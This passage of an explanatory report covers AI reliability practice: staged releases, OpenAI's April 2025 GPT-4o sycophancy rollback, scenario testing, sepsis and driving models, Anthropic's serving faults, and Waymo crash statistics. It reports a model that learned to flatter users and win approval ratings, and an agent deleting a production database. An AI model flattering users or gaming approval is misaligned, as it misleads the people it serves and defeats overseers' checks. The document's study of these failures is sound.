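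Separating the databases was the most important change, since it would probably have prevented this deletion whatever the agent did. SaaStr was less satisfied with the freeze, because a planning mode stops changes only while the user stays in it.

Recovery also takes more than one step. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback restores the development database only if the user chooses to include it, and it does not restore the production database. The user has to restore that separately, from a history of 7 or 28 days depending on the subscription, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Replit says the user must also roll back the application and publish it again, because restoring the production database does not restore the application. A user who restores only the database may end up with new software running on old data.

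Users can also undo the separation between development and production databases. Replit's *Development and production* warns that an application may use a database other than the built-in one if its code contains a connection to it. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a customer who understood why the databases were separate found this annoying and asked how to go back. Other users suggested ways, such as connecting the live application to the development database.

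AI developers have had comparable accidents when cyber evaluations of their own agents spilled over into real systems. Pan and colleagues, citing accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, note that these tests ran with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off.

### Releasing a model in stages

A company can limit the harm from a bad model by releasing it gradually. It might send 1 per cent of conversations to the new model and the rest to the old one, compare the results, and then raise the share to 5, 25 and finally 100 per cent. If the new model does worse, the company sends all conversations back to the old one, which is still running. In a version of this called an A/B test, the company compares how two groups of users respond to the two models.

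Small release stages reveal common failures but often miss rare ones. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and the new model gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 20,000. After full release, that would happen about 50 times a day. At 1 per cent of traffic, it would happen about once every two days, with a 61 per cent chance of no cases on the first day. The company would have to stay at this stage for six days to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one case, and someone would still have to notice it.

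The early traffic must also resemble what comes later. Knight installed its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the trading programme that used the code did not start until 1 August, so the staged installation could not test how the code would handle the programme's orders.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had passed a small-scale test with users, but OpenAI had to withdraw it because it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

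The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

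Before release, the results of OpenAI's usual tests on prepared questions generally looked good. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute this. It trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

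A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because its measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval would also score well on the test. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the answers by other standards.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The episode shows the value of having a quick, partial remedy available while a slower, more complete one is under way.

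OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let users who wanted to give feedback try some updates early. It had explained little about this update because it expected the effects to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations.

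These commitments address the mistakes that OpenAI identified, but outsiders cannot easily judge their effect because the company gave no baseline figures for how sycophantic the model had become or how many people it had affected. Giving testers more power to block releases will also delay some good updates, since testers will sometimes be wrong when they feel that something is off.

### What a rollback cannot fix

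Withdrawing a model for safety reasons can cause malfunctions for customers who depend on it. An insurer, for example, may have spent months adjusting its instructions so that one model extracts dates and amounts correctly from claim forms. If the developer replaces that model overnight, the new one may be better in general but still write dates in a format that the insurer's software misreads. With a few months' notice, the insurer could run both models on the same forms and compare the results, but a developer cannot give that much notice when the old model is dangerous.

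People who use a chatbot for personal advice may also notice a sudden change in its manner. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun to use ChatGPT this way and that it had not given them enough attention. The sycophantic update was riskier for these users than for someone asking for a recipe, and they may also have found its withdrawal more disruptive.

A rollback removes only what the latest update added, so the older model may have the same defect in a milder form. OpenAI described the version of GPT-4o it restored as more balanced, but also said it had discussed the model's risk of sycophancy for some time before the April update. A rollback also doesn't help when the fault is in the servers and software that run the model, as it was in Anthropic's service problems of 2025.

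Switching to a backup model protects a company well against an outage, particularly if the backup runs on another provider's computers. It protects less well against a wrong answer, because the two models may have been trained on much of the same text and so share a defect.

The most independent fallback for an essential service is one that does not use a language model. For example, a pharmacy that withdraws its chatbot can show customers its opening hours, a search box for its leaflets and a pharmacist's telephone number. This fallback answers fewer questions, and callers may have to wait, but a defect in the chatbot's model cannot affect it.

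## How is reliability tested across different operating conditions?

A company can plan a fallback only if it knows when the main system is likely to fail. Engineers usually have to find this out by testing because, according to the National Academies, mathematical proofs of a neural network's behaviour cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. The tests must cover the conditions of use, estimate error rates and expose accidental cues the model has learned.

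### From an ODD to a list of tests

A tester begins with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and divides each condition into a few settings. For a robotaxi, light might be day, dusk or night, and rain might be absent, light or heavy. The tester then adds events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Conditions and events together make a scenario, which usually covers a few seconds of driving.

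There are too many scenarios to test them all. Ten conditions with four settings each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million, before testers add any events. Testers often use a few dozen tests that together include every pair of settings at least once. These tests would include heavy rain at night but could miss a failure that also requires a pedestrian in dark clothing. Testers therefore add combinations based on crash records and their knowledge of the sensors.

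The edges of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed to operate in, need their own tests. If a self-driving car's ODD requires at least 100 metres of visibility in fog, the car should drive properly at 110 metres. At 90 metres, it should not start a trip, and it should stop safely if it is already driving.

Testers also need to decide whether they are estimating a failure rate or looking for weaknesses. A random sample of ordinary trips is good for estimating the rate but contains few difficult cases. A set of deliberately difficult trips reveals more weaknesses, but its raw failure rate will be far higher than the rate passengers would experience.

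### Simulation, closed tracks and real use

In a simulator, engineers can run a scenario with a pedestrian and a van thousands of times overnight, changing the pedestrian's speed and the van's position, without endangering anyone. They can also repeat the same tests after every software update.

But a simulator contains only what its makers put into it, so it cannot reveal an event that nobody imagined or show how often any event happens on real roads. Simulated camera images may also lack the spray, dirt and reflections that interfere with real cameras. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash similarly assumed perfect sensors. When engineers replay a recorded trip with new software, the other drivers in the recording do not react to what the car now does.

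Engineers can check a driving simulator by staging some of its scenarios on a closed track and comparing results such as where the car starts to brake. If the results match on a dry track, that is good evidence that the simulator is accurate for dry roads but weak evidence that it is accurate for wet ones.

A track test uses the real car, with dummies for people and sprinklers for rain. Track tests are slow and expensive, and sprinklers may not reproduce the drops, spray and grey light of a real storm. Real use includes these conditions, but testers cannot choose when they occur. If 0.5 per cent of trips are foggy, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a week will make about five in fog, and those trips are useful only if the operator records the fog.

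Small changes can greatly affect reliability. The National Academies describe a robot that became far less successful at grasping objects when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed. Changing one factor at a time helps testers find the cause of a failure, but some failures appear only when two factors change together.

### Why one average misleads

Suppose a robotaxi fails on 1 trip in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 500 in heavy rain. Its operator moves it from a city where 2 per cent of trips are in heavy rain to one where 20 per cent are.

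| City | Clear-weather failures per million trips | Rain failures per million trips | All failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (2% rainy trips) | 98 | 40 | 138 |
| Wet (20% rainy trips) | 80 | 400 | 480 |

The overall failure rate is about 3.5 times as high in the wet city, although the car is the same. An operator who had only the dry city's average would expect 138 failures and get 480.

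Averages can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Say a competitor's cars in the wet city fail on 1 trip in 12,500 in clear weather and 1 in 600 in heavy rain. They fail less often than the first company's cars in both conditions, but they average about 397 failures per million trips, nearly three times the figure the first company reports from the dry city.

If both companies published their rates by condition, anyone could combine those rates with a city's weather records to predict the failure rate there. The prediction would still depend on how the conditions were categorized, because heavy rain in Mumbai differs from heavy rain in Manchester, and a car may cope with only one of them.

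### Benchmarks for corrupted and unfamiliar data

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a public test that applies 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow, fog and digital noise, to a standard set of 50,000 photographs, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier at the time, labelled about 76 per cent of the clean photographs correctly but only about 39 per cent of the damaged ones on average. It was much more accurate than AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, but the damage caused no fewer extra errors.

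Artificial fog only approximates real fog, and many real-world changes do not involve damage. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) therefore assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with differences between training data and new data that occur in practice. One dataset tests whether a model can detect tumours in images of tissue. A model trained on slides from three hospitals was right about 93 per cent of the time on new slides from the same hospitals and about 70 per cent on slides from another hospital. Differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue caused many of the errors. Training methods designed to handle such differences did not reliably close the gap.

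Bad weather still causes problems for newer software, such as the person detector that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2026. Newer models can also fail in a way that accuracy scores do not reveal. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o, on road scenes with clean images, damaged images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers even without an image, apparently by guessing from the question and general knowledge of traffic. A model whose score holds up in fog may therefore never have been relying on the image. Better models have since replaced these, but testers can still use the no-image check on any new model.

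### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American company whose software stores many hospitals' patient records, sold a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. The company developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outside researchers published a large test of it.

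*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

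A common measure of a sepsis prediction model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing at random would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Part of that gap may come from the definition of failure rather than from Michigan's patients, because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic also objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That objection would carry more weight if the threshold were the only problem. Changing the threshold trades missed cases for false alarms, but it cannot make the score better at separating patients who develop sepsis from those who don't.

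The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in nine hospitals of one network and found scores from 0.55 to 0.73. The model tended to do worse in the hospitals that need it most, those where sepsis was more common.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients each hospital treated. A second study by Wong and colleagues, covering 24 hospitals in early 2020, found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Some of those alerts may have been right, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But Michigan's hospital judged so many of them false that it switched the alerts off in April 2020.

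Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and started recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. It also made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. This mattered because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, in which case an alert adds little.

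In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used Michigan records to test whether a sepsis model's performance depended on when it made its predictions. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the score was close to chance. Testers therefore need to specify when a prediction must arrive as well as which patients it is for.

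A weak model can still help in the right setting. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to care with or without alerts from Epic's model. Both the doctors and a pharmacist received the alerts. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. The trial measured how quickly staff acted in one emergency department, while the Michigan findings concern how many cases the model found across a hospital, so the two results are compatible.

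### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving perceives the road with cameras alone. The company began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added a monitor that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into this monitor after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

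NHTSA investigators had identified nine crashes by March 2026, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes they had reviewed, the car's visibility monitor failed to recognise the poor visibility, warned the driver only just before impact, or both. In some, the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on a better monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the glare problem. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it, or in which cars.

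Nine crashes among about 2.4 million cars are not enough to calculate a crash rate for fog or glare. There may have been more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently. But the details of the nine crashes are evidence of a problem, because ordinary conditions impaired the cameras and the drivers got little or no warning.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, is a good example of how to request results by condition. The agency wants three measurements:

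- the greatest distance at which the system detects an object
- the greatest distance at which it can classify one
- how accurately it measures relative speed

It wants each of them for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the density of the fog or the range of visibility. If Tesla has neither these measurements nor comparable test data, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions.

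These distances determine how fast a car can safely travel. A car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour needs 105 metres to stop if it starts braking half a second after detecting an obstacle and slows at 5 m/s². If fog reduces its detection distance to 60 metres, it should go no faster than about 80 kilometres per hour, a limit that testers could not work out from its clear-weather detection distance alone.

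NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the monitor, and how often the monitor was right and wrong. It asked Tesla to explain a 2024 change that turned one of the warnings from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about attempts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

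The letter requests monthly mileage for each driving mode but not mileage in fog or glare, which is needed to calculate crash rates for those conditions. Tesla might struggle to supply it, because a car that does not detect fog cannot record driving through it. Somebody would have to match the trips with weather records, which would be little help with low sun or sudden dust clouds.

Tesla's public statements make it harder to determine the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. NHTSA quoted a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked the company whether this and similar statements are accurate.

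Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about unnecessary braking. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and is now at the engineering analysis stage, which can lead to a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) says the investigation was continuing in October, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall over the problem.

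### Anthropic's serving faults

A chatbot's operating conditions include the computers that run it. The same model can give worse answers on one server than on another, and users cannot tell which one they are using. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and aims for equal quality on all of them.

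On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread work among its servers made the problem worse, and it peaked at 16 per cent of requests in one hour on 31 August.

About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the router tended to keep a conversation on the server where it had started. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent. Customers could therefore have very different experiences of the same model.

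The other two faults affected servers with Google's TPU chips. A wrong setting introduced on 25 August occasionally made the model produce very unlikely words, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer.

The remaining fault was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. When Claude picks its next word, a shortcut quickly finds the most probable candidates, but under some conditions it returned completely wrong ones. A workaround added in December 2024 for what looked like a different problem had hidden this defect until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The defect came and went depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

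Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the damage. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

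This kind of fault is easy to miss in an average score. As a rough example, suppose a model answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers that to 60 per cent for the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, whereas chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. Even if it affects 16 per cent of requests, the average falls by only 3.2 points. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were, so the real effect on its tests could have been larger or smaller.

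Reporting results separately for each type of server would have made the same fault much easier to find, because the faulty group's average would have dropped by the full 20 points. The tests would also have needed to follow the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It fixed the routing, reversed the changes behind the other two faults and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

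### Accelerated testing

Waiting for failures in normal use can take years. Makers of electronics have long avoided this by heating components so that they wear out sooner. For many kinds of wear, the acceleration factor is

AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the energy needed to start the process that causes the wear, and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a component tested at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours of testing stand for nearly nine years of use.

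The calculation holds only if heat speeds up the same process that causes failures in normal use. If the solder melts at 300 °C, for example, the test doesn't show how long the component would last at 55 °C.

Pan and colleagues identify three ways to accelerate tests of AI systems: more use, harder inputs and harsher environments. To increase use, a company might give an agent a month's worth of tasks in a day. The results apply to normal use if failures depend on the number of tasks, but not if they depend on time, for example because a password expires after three weeks or customers' questions change with the season. Too many tasks at once can also overload the servers and cause failures that would not occur at the normal pace.

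Harsher operating conditions include dim light, vibration and a poor network connection. Testing a camera system in heavy fog helps predict how it will perform in moderate fog if performance declines steadily as the fog thickens. A learned model may be less predictable. It might work in thick fog, which appeared in its training data, and fail in a thin haze, which did not, so testers should try several fog densities rather than only the thickest.

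Harder inputs include mistyped questions, planted errors and images altered to fool the model. The National Academies report that on one established benchmark of altered images, the best classifiers have not achieved much more than 70 per cent accuracy. This figure measures resistance to deliberate attack and cannot be converted into an error rate for ordinary photographs, because most of those have not been altered to fool a model.

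To turn results on hard inputs into a failure rate for normal use, a tester needs to know how often those inputs occur. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles. A tester stages 10,000 of these manoeuvres, as many as would occur in a billion miles of ordinary driving, and the car being tested crashes in three. The estimated rate for this kind of crash is 3 per billion miles. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen every 20,000 miles, the true rate is five times as high, even though the test was sound.

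Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) automated this method in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated traffic to make dangerous moves at critical moments and weighted each result by how likely that move was in natural driving. In their tests, which included a real car on a track surrounded by simulated traffic, this was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as waiting for the same events to occur naturally. The speed-up is real only if the model of natural driving is accurate, particularly for rare moves, which have the least data. The method also leaves out any danger that the simulated traffic cannot create, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

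## How much evidence shows that serious failures are rare?

Counting failures in ordinary use doesn't require estimating how often each danger arises, but a system may run for years without a serious failure. A record with no serious failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and the longer the record, the lower the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a delivery robot makes 300 trips without a failure. It may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky: a robot that fails on 1 trip in 200 has a 22 per cent chance of such a run. The chance of n clean trips is again (1 − p)^n, if each trip fails independently with probability p. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

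(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of trips without a failure. After 300 such trips, the robot's failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1 per cent. For a two-sided interval, with 2.5 per cent at each end, analysts use about 3.7 instead of 3, which is why the limit for FAME's 100 scenarios without a false alarm was 3.6 per cent. If the robot fails once, analysts divide 4.7 instead of 3 by the number of trips, and if it fails twice, they divide 6.3.

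As with any reliability figure, the limit holds only for trips like the ones already made.

### 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

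Safe cars can easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, takes about 8.8 billion miles.

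### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much stricter target. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each type of failure that would probably destroy an airliner to occur, on average, no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

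Engineers can calculate the failure rate of hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but they cannot do this for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered whether testing could establish the rate instead. By the rule of three, a claim of less than one failure per billion hours needs 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or a thousand computers about 342 years.

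Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an engineer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only one in two. To be 99 per cent sure about the next 1,000 hours, the engineer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure.

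Both papers claim only that testing cannot demonstrate this level of reliability, not that software cannot achieve it. Consistent with this, the FAA relies on how strictly the developers worked rather than on a measured failure rate for the software, with the most demanding procedures for functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually have some view of a program's safety before they test it. They may know how the developers built the software, how similar products performed and what reviewers found. Suppose this evidence makes them 90 per cent confident that a program has no catastrophic fault, and they think a faulty one would fail about once in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the probability of a fault falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But if a faulty program would fail only once in 10 million hours,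 the same test leaves the probability at almost exactly 10 per cent. For the rarest failures, the engineers' conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on what they believed before the test.

Designers can also assign the critical task to a component simple enough to verify, as in the Simplex architecture. The proof then covers that component but not the measurements it depends on, which are usually harder to verify when they come from a learned perception system.

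Another approach is to use two independent channels. If both must fail in the same hour to cause a disaster, each can fail once in about 32,000 hours and the pair will still meet the billion-hour target. Each channel would need 95,000 hours of testing, which 100 computers could do in six weeks. But this calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, which students had written separately, and a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how rarely two channels fail together takes as long as testing a single system to the same target.

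For cars, the most practical approach is to count milder events, which happen more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argues that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of the two mildest classes of collision. The same distance would have provided almost no useful evidence about the rate of deaths.

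Mild collisions predict deaths only if the ratio between them is known, and automated cars may not share the human ratio. A car that brakes too readily might have many minor collisions and few deaths, while one that drives smoothly but cannot detect people lying in the road might have the reverse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes at several companies from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large in the driverless group as in the human one, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to include. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also underrepresented in the driverless group. The language model used to sort the crash reports often misclassified them, but correcting its errors would strengthen the single-vehicle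 result.

### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Road deaths are rare, but far more common than the FAA's target for aircraft, and injuries are more common still, so a large robotaxi fleet can collect useful evidence within a few years. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent than for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent). Waymo's summary of the paper gives reductions of 92 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent for those that injured cyclists. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash.

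The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage for the areas where Waymo operates. Kusano and colleagues included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not then use. Crash rates vary within a city, so the researchers weighted each district by Waymo's mileage there.

Because people don't report some crashes, the researchers also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers, using a federal estimate that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. They made no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments.

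Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These figures have not been peer reviewed. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
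| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt has to be about the comparison itself. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 per cent lower.

### Objections to the comparison

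Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has done one. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. This accounted for both the trivial scrapes that only robotaxi companies must report and the real crashes that human drivers don't report.

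Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They did not match the human benchmark by district. Roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less accounted for 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 8 per cent of the human ones, so the two groups were probably driving on rather different streets.

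Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, with nobody inside to injure. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were unoccupied. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of human-driven ones, but the driverless share rose to 44 per cent when the car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result, though they must explain some of the fall in injuries.

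The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for judging its effect on today's roads, and that nobody records the mileage of sober, attentive drivers separately. An insurance study accounts for the age of the cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is not an independent check.

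Professional drivers would be another demanding benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but had data on only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. Waymo says no public source yet covers ride-hailing crashes and mileage across enough outcomes.

The method also leaves out crashes between two other vehicles that a Waymo car contributed to without being touched. Police records also omit vehicles that contribute without contact, so the comparison is consistent, but it could miss harm from a robotaxi that makes other drivers swerve. Even a fair comparison would not show whether a better average safety record is enough to permit use, and neither Waymo nor the IIHS researchers claim that it does.

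### Outcomes that still lack enough miles

The 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. But their calculation assumes a fleet with no deaths, and their human rate covers all American roads, including freeways. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo had three, the difference could easily be due to chance, because the probability of three or fewer is 15 per cent when the expected number is six. Waymo therefore reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

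The IIHS results show the same problem for rare types of crash. A ratio below 1 means Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
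| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The cyclist result is compatible with Waymo being much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's later figures are more reassuring, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists compared with 65 expected at the human rate. They cover five times as many miles, but they also use a different benchmark, which gives more weight to the dense districts where Waymo's cars drive. Those districts probably have more cyclists.

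Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles to make a comparison. Its current cities get little snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about winter driving. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate for most other companies, because those companies publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to.

### Disengagements in California

Before driverless services had enough miles to count crashes, people often judged companies by disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode. The California records from 2017 to 2019 that Pan and colleagues analysed contain 479 of them at four companies. The researchers wanted to know whether each company was improving. They modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

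miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where α sets the company's starting rate and β is the monthly change in its logarithm. A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling.

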